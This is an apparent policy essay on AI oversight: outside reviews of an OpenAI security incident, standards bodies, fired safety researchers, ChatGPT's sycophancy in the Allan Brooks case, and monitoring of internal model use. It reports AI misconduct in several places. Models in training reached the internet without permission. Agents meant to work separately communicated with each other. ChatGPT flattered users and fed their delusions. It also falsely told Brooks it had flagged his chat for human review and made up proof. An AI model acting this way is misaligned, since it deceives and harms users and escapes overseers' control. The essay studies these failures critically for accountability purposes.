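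The review's narrow scope is harder to defend. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, traces the trouble to two months before the break-in, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI later noticed that agents supposed to be working separately were communicating. A review of one week in July can't do much to establish who at the company knew about these earlier signs, what they did about them, or why the testing went on, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for those answers.

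OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, covers the events from before the attack to the days after it, and shows that the company's monitoring was inadequate. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had asked for the logs themselves. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its technical presentation, its reports and the outside review. In a second letter, Casar called this answer "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI may have good reason not to publish logs of a successful attack, since they could teach other people how to repeat it. A regulator could still read them in confidence, for as long as it needed to, and choose which weeks to examine.

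The incident changed OpenAI's position. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against, as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI said its own new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that similar requirements would burden smaller developers more if they ever applied to them. A rule that applies to every developer can therefore give large companies an advantage over small ones. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 reduces this problem, but it also exempts small developers, including any whose models are dangerous.

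OpenAI now also supports two California bills on outside checks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane names SB 813, which covers the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, which covers standards for AI auditors. This is quite a change, since a New York legislator had accused the company of working to weaken audit requirements in other states. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would license independent organizations to verify frontier companies' safety claims. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the act with the example of Boeing, which does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural fault is ready to fly.

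### Guidelight and the companies' own body

In May 2026, without waiting for Congress to act, Adler and Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, founded Guidelight AI Standards. The organization writes safety standards for frontier developers, including one on transparency and one on testing for dangerous capabilities, and grades the companies against them. It has also graded companies on how well they control the AI agents they use internally.

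This partly answers Gallagher's complaint, since someone other than the companies is writing the standards. A legislature that did not want to draft technical rules could adopt Guidelight's, much as American regulators rely on the accounting board. Until one does, Guidelight cannot demand documents or fine anyone, and a bad grade can hurt a company only by damaging its reputation. The race to the top depends on the same pressure, which Adler has argued is not enough. The least careful developer may also be the one most willing to ignore a bad grade.

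Guidelight's independence is open to question for two reasons. First, both founders have publicly opposed OpenAI. Adler joined the brief against its restructuring, and Hedley helped lead the Not For Private Gain campaign, so OpenAI could object that its critics are grading it. Second, Guidelight has worked alongside some of the companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits Guidelight and Encode with organizing an open letter that drew support from some frontier companies, though not from the heads of Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. A grader that needs companies' goodwill for its other projects has something to lose by giving them failing grades, though working with them on a letter does not itself compromise a grade. Published criteria help with both concerns because readers can check a grade against the evidence.

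OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a self-regulatory body. Unlike Guidelight, it could make its members open their records as a condition of membership. But the members would have a say in the rules and might settle on a standard that they all already meet. American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body that writes rules and fines its members, but a federal agency supervises it and most brokers have to join. Without a similar requirement to join, the AI companies' body would also face Adler's adoption problem, since it could not bind a developer that stayed out.

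### Employees who raise the alarm

Outside reviewers see what a company shows them, so they depend on employees who know where to look. Adler's criticisms of OpenAI draw on what he saw there. He has written less about protecting whistleblowers than about his other proposals. No post from his newsletter's first five months is devoted to it, and it was not the main subject of the brief he joined in Musk's lawsuit, which he discussed with The Cognitive Revolution.

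In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter that made the fullest early case for whistleblower protection. *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that they accused AI companies of retaliating against people who spoke out. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, if a company cuts its safety testing from three weeks to one and no law sets a minimum, it may be free to fire an employee who reports the change.

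SB 53 closes part of this gap. Since a large developer must now follow its published framework, an employee who reports a breach of it is reporting a violation of the law. The law also protects employees who report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities, even legal ones, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it protects only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, not to a journalist or an outside safety group.

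That limit mattered in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October, Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but did not say what the three had shared.

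The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor what AI models do. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the disagreement as being about how staff may work with outside evaluators.

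OpenAI's argument has some force. A frontier company holds secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal, and it can't let each employee decide which ones to share, even with good motives. Being allowed to talk to METR also doesn't necessarily mean being allowed to tell it everything. But OpenAI has asked the public to accept its finding without seeing the evidence, and Adler objects to the same arrangement in safety testing.

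Whistleblower protections like SB 53's would probably not have helped the three much. METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company, and the three say they were doing assigned work, not reporting a danger. The proposal in the 2024 letter is closer to their situation, because under it companies would let staff raise concerns anonymously with a suitable independent organization as well as with boards and regulators. A law on outside audits could go further by giving employees an explicit right to answer an approved auditor's questions and requiring the auditor to keep the company's secrets. An independent official could then review a disputed disclosure in private and decide whether the employee had disclosed too much.

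The researchers said that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals, internally and publicly, had made people at the company less willing to disagree openly about safety. If the researchers are right, the next team of investigators may find fewer people willing to talk to them, even if they get the same six days in the office.

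## Honest chatbots and monitoring for harm

Outsiders can check an AI company without help from its staff by testing its chatbots once they are on the market. Adler did this with ChatGPT in May 2025. On 25 April OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

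### Testing for flattery

OpenAI's release process included no tests for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but its other test results were good and users in a trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called that decision wrong. Users' approval may have been part of the problem. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

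Adler's former team had tested whether models could trick people into accepting insecure code or sway their votes, and he wondered why nobody had caught ChatGPT's sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether withdrawing the update had solved the problem. The tests were public and cheap, and he ran them himself in an hour. He called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave".

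Odd test results are a problem for anyone who wants to require testing, because a company could run the tests and still not know whether it had fixed its model. Adler told Fortune (2025) that training a model against flattery might only hide the obvious kind. A later study in *Science* gives this worry some support. Researchers changed the tone of a chatbot's answers while keeping the content the same, and Fortune (2026) reports that the change did not affect the results. A company could therefore make its chatbot sound less gushing without improving its advice.

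Sycophancy also weakens the argument that competition will make AI safer. Customers complain about an unreliable model, but many like one that agrees with them, at least in the moment. A company that reduces sycophancy may therefore lose users to one that doesn't.

### What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT, or more than 14 hours a day. The conversation ran to more than a million words. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. He kept asking whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to a psychiatry podcast's account of the case by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. Brooks finally gave up the belief with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

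Adler got the full transcript from Brooks and published his analysis on 2 October, in a post about reducing "chatbot psychosis". The part that disturbed him most came near the end, when Brooks had realized what was happening and wanted to report it. ChatGPT promised to pass the conversation to OpenAI's reviewers "right now", and later said it had marked it for human review. When Brooks asked for proof, it made up more details. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler found ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see the system OpenAI uses to flag conversations.

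ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, began to wonder whether it had gained this ability since he left. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. An ordinary user would have had little chance of finding this out.

Adler proposes that a chatbot should answer truthfully when people ask what it can do, and that companies should keep those answers accurate. Companies would have to keep updating the answers because a product's features change after its model finishes training. The demand is still modest, and it is easy to check because OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT can file a report. Judging when encouragement becomes harmful is harder, since experts may disagree. To check a chatbot's answers about itself, a tester could ask it about a list of features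 and compare what it says with the facts.

An honest answer would have sent Brooks to OpenAI's support team sooner, though it would not have ended his belief in the mathematics. The support team also responded badly. When Brooks wrote to describe the harm to him and included excerpts from the conversation, he got automated messages, then largely generic replies, including advice on changing his personalization settings. Adler therefore wants companies to staff support properly, with people trained to handle such reports.

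### Tools that OpenAI already had

OpenAI also had tools that could have caught the problem earlier. In March 2025, the company and the MIT Media Lab had released a set of classifiers, automated tools that sort messages into categories, for studying users' emotional well-being. One category covers messages in which the chatbot agrees with the user without wavering. OpenAI called the work a first step and did not commit to using the tools in its product.

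Adler ran some of these tools on Brooks's conversation. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, the tools marked more than 85% as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. These results show that the conversation had plenty of warning signs and that existing software could find them. They don't measure how often the same tools would flag a harmless conversation, since Adler chose one that he knew had gone wrong.

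Adler wants companies to run such tools on live conversations and act on what they find. He also suggests searching conversations by concept, so that a company that learns of one bad case can look for similar ones with different wording. He would also have chatbots nudge people to start new chats more often. OpenAI says that ChatGPT already does this and acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Brooks's escape fits this idea, since Gemini did not have ChatGPT's three-week history of agreeing with him.

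Other companies' chatbots have the same fault to different degrees. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a study in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis in conversations with several chatbots. Grok and Gemini encouraged the user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT did much better. Gemini's poor result is a reason not to read too much into its help for Brooks. The differences between chatbots also support Adler's view that the problem can be solved, and that some companies will be slower than others to solve it.

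### Asking for regular figures

In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems linked to the chatbot. Adler objected in a *New York Times* essay on 28 October, arguing that the public should get evidence that the problems had been mitigated. He also called on AI companies to publish regular figures on mental-health harm.

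The day before, OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites this alongside Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users. Together, the two figures imply about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI also reported a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards, and it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests.

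These were real improvements, but OpenAI had chosen what to measure. When mental-health experts compared its new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired answers, a smaller but still good improvement. Raicu quotes Adler's earlier warning that companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". OpenAI also can't show whether the problem is growing with a single estimate. It would have to publish the same measure repeatedly, including in months when the results got worse.

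Independent researchers had little data on harm from chatbots. Psychiatric Times (2025) found no systematic monitoring of it, so its review relied heavily on news reports.

Anthropic has since published such figures. In 2026 it reported that a classifier had found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to Willison. The overall rate alone would not have shown that sycophancy was more common in these conversations, where it may do the most harm.

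### Privacy, false alarms and cause

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and many would not want the company to search those conversations for signs of illness. Built In, a technology site, suggests health-privacy rules as a benchmark for handling them. The privacy objection is stronger against acting on a particular person's messages than against Adler's call for regular figures, which a company can estimate from a sample without identifying anyone. Software can screen conversations first, but a person eventually has to read the serious cases, and most users, unlike Brooks, will not have asked for that.

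False alarms are a bigger practical problem because the condition is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the people who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. With OpenAI's figures, it would correctly flag about 504,000 people a week and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only about 6% of the people it flagged would be showing those signs. These error rates are invented, and a company could do better by waiting for repeated signs, of which Brooks's conversation had many. But the high share of false alarms is a strong argument for gentle responses. Wrongly suggesting a break to a novelist or an eccentric mathematician does very little harm. A mistake would do far more harm if the chatbot refused to discuss strange ideas or the company called the police.

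Critics also ask whether chatbots make people ill or simply attract people who already are. "AI psychosis" is not a clinical diagnosis, and the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* uses the term both for new delusions and for existing ones that deepen with heavy use. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimates that it affects between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people a year, depending on how strict the definition is. If that rate held for 800 million users, there would be 8,000 to 80,000 cases a year. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% is much higher because it counts everyone who shows signs of illness, whatever the cause. But it is still well below the share of adults with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, so a count of messages must miss many people who are ill.

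*Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, the title of a Slow Boring article, seems the most plausible position. It is enough to justify most of Adler's remedies, since a company that knows vulnerable people use its product has reason to protect them even if it did not make them vulnerable. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for his demand for figures. A raw count would make a chatbot look dangerous if it simply had more users who were already unwell. Companies would therefore need to publish how their models respond as well as how many users are in distress. The experiment with the invented user avoids this problem because every chatbot was tested with the same user.

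### The states go to court

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

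The states coordinated the suits and share lawyers but filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so different courts could reach different conclusions about much the same complaint. The cases are at an early stage. Florida had already sued in June, and dozens of private suits are also under way. In one, Michael Lines alleges that ChatGPT kept feeding his religious delusions even after he told it he feared he was delusional (Ars Technica, *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus*, 2026).

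The suits could get Adler some of what he wants, because courts can make a company hand over internal records. They could also make companies less willing to disclose anything voluntarily, since plaintiffs could use a company's frank estimate of how many users it may have harmed as evidence against it. A company can avoid that risk by never measuring the harm. A law that required the same figures from every large chatbot provider would remove that advantage.

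### Watching what models do inside the company

On 4 April 2025, a month before he tested ChatGPT for flattery, Adler proposed that AI companies monitor how their own staff use AI. He made the proposal in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, titled *AI companies should monitor their internal AI use* in his newsletter. Companies use powerful unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze safety test results. A model that behaved deceptively in that work could weaken the security meant to contain it, or make a dangerous model look safe. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile even if a company fully trusts its employees.

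Adler concluded from public materials that most of this use went unmonitored. He advised readers to assume so unless a company specifically said otherwise. He compared AI companies to biology labs, which have to control their conditions carefully because a leaked pathogen can harm people outside. A carmaker testing a prototype on its own grounds doesn't pose this danger. One reader thought aircraft test flights were a better comparison, since a plane can crash beyond the airfield. Adler replied that he also wanted to convey that a containment breach might be irreversible.

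At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyze the logs for misbehavior such as scheming, and follow up on anything worrying. As models become more capable, he expects companies to need systems that can intervene while the models are working. The follow-up matters as much as the logs. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI's classifiers could detect what was happening to Brooks but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

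Monitoring can detect behavior that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI restored limited staff access to a model it had paused over safety failures. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored internal use had revealed behavior that earlier tests had not caught.

Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A rival that skips monitoring can use that computing power for research, which puts a careful company at a disadvantage, just as long safety tests do. Adler thinks companies unwilling to monitor everything could still take useful steps in the meantime, and reviewing logs afterward should cost less than supervising all work as it happens.

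Confidentiality is a harder problem. Complete logs would hold a company's research plans and security weaknesses in one place, making them an attractive target for theft. They would also record questions that employees thought were private. If a researcher used a model to help draft a safety complaint, the logs could reveal it to the managers she was complaining about. Companies could limit who reads the logs and for what purpose, and after the three dismissals at OpenAI, employees would probably want those limits in writing.

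OpenAI now promises much of what Adler asked for. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its statement of 18 November 2026, the company divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a review before a model moves between stages. It says it will test a model's alignment and closely monitor its behavior during internal use. It trains models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

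These are still OpenAI's own rules, and outsiders such as Guidelight have few ways to check them. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in.
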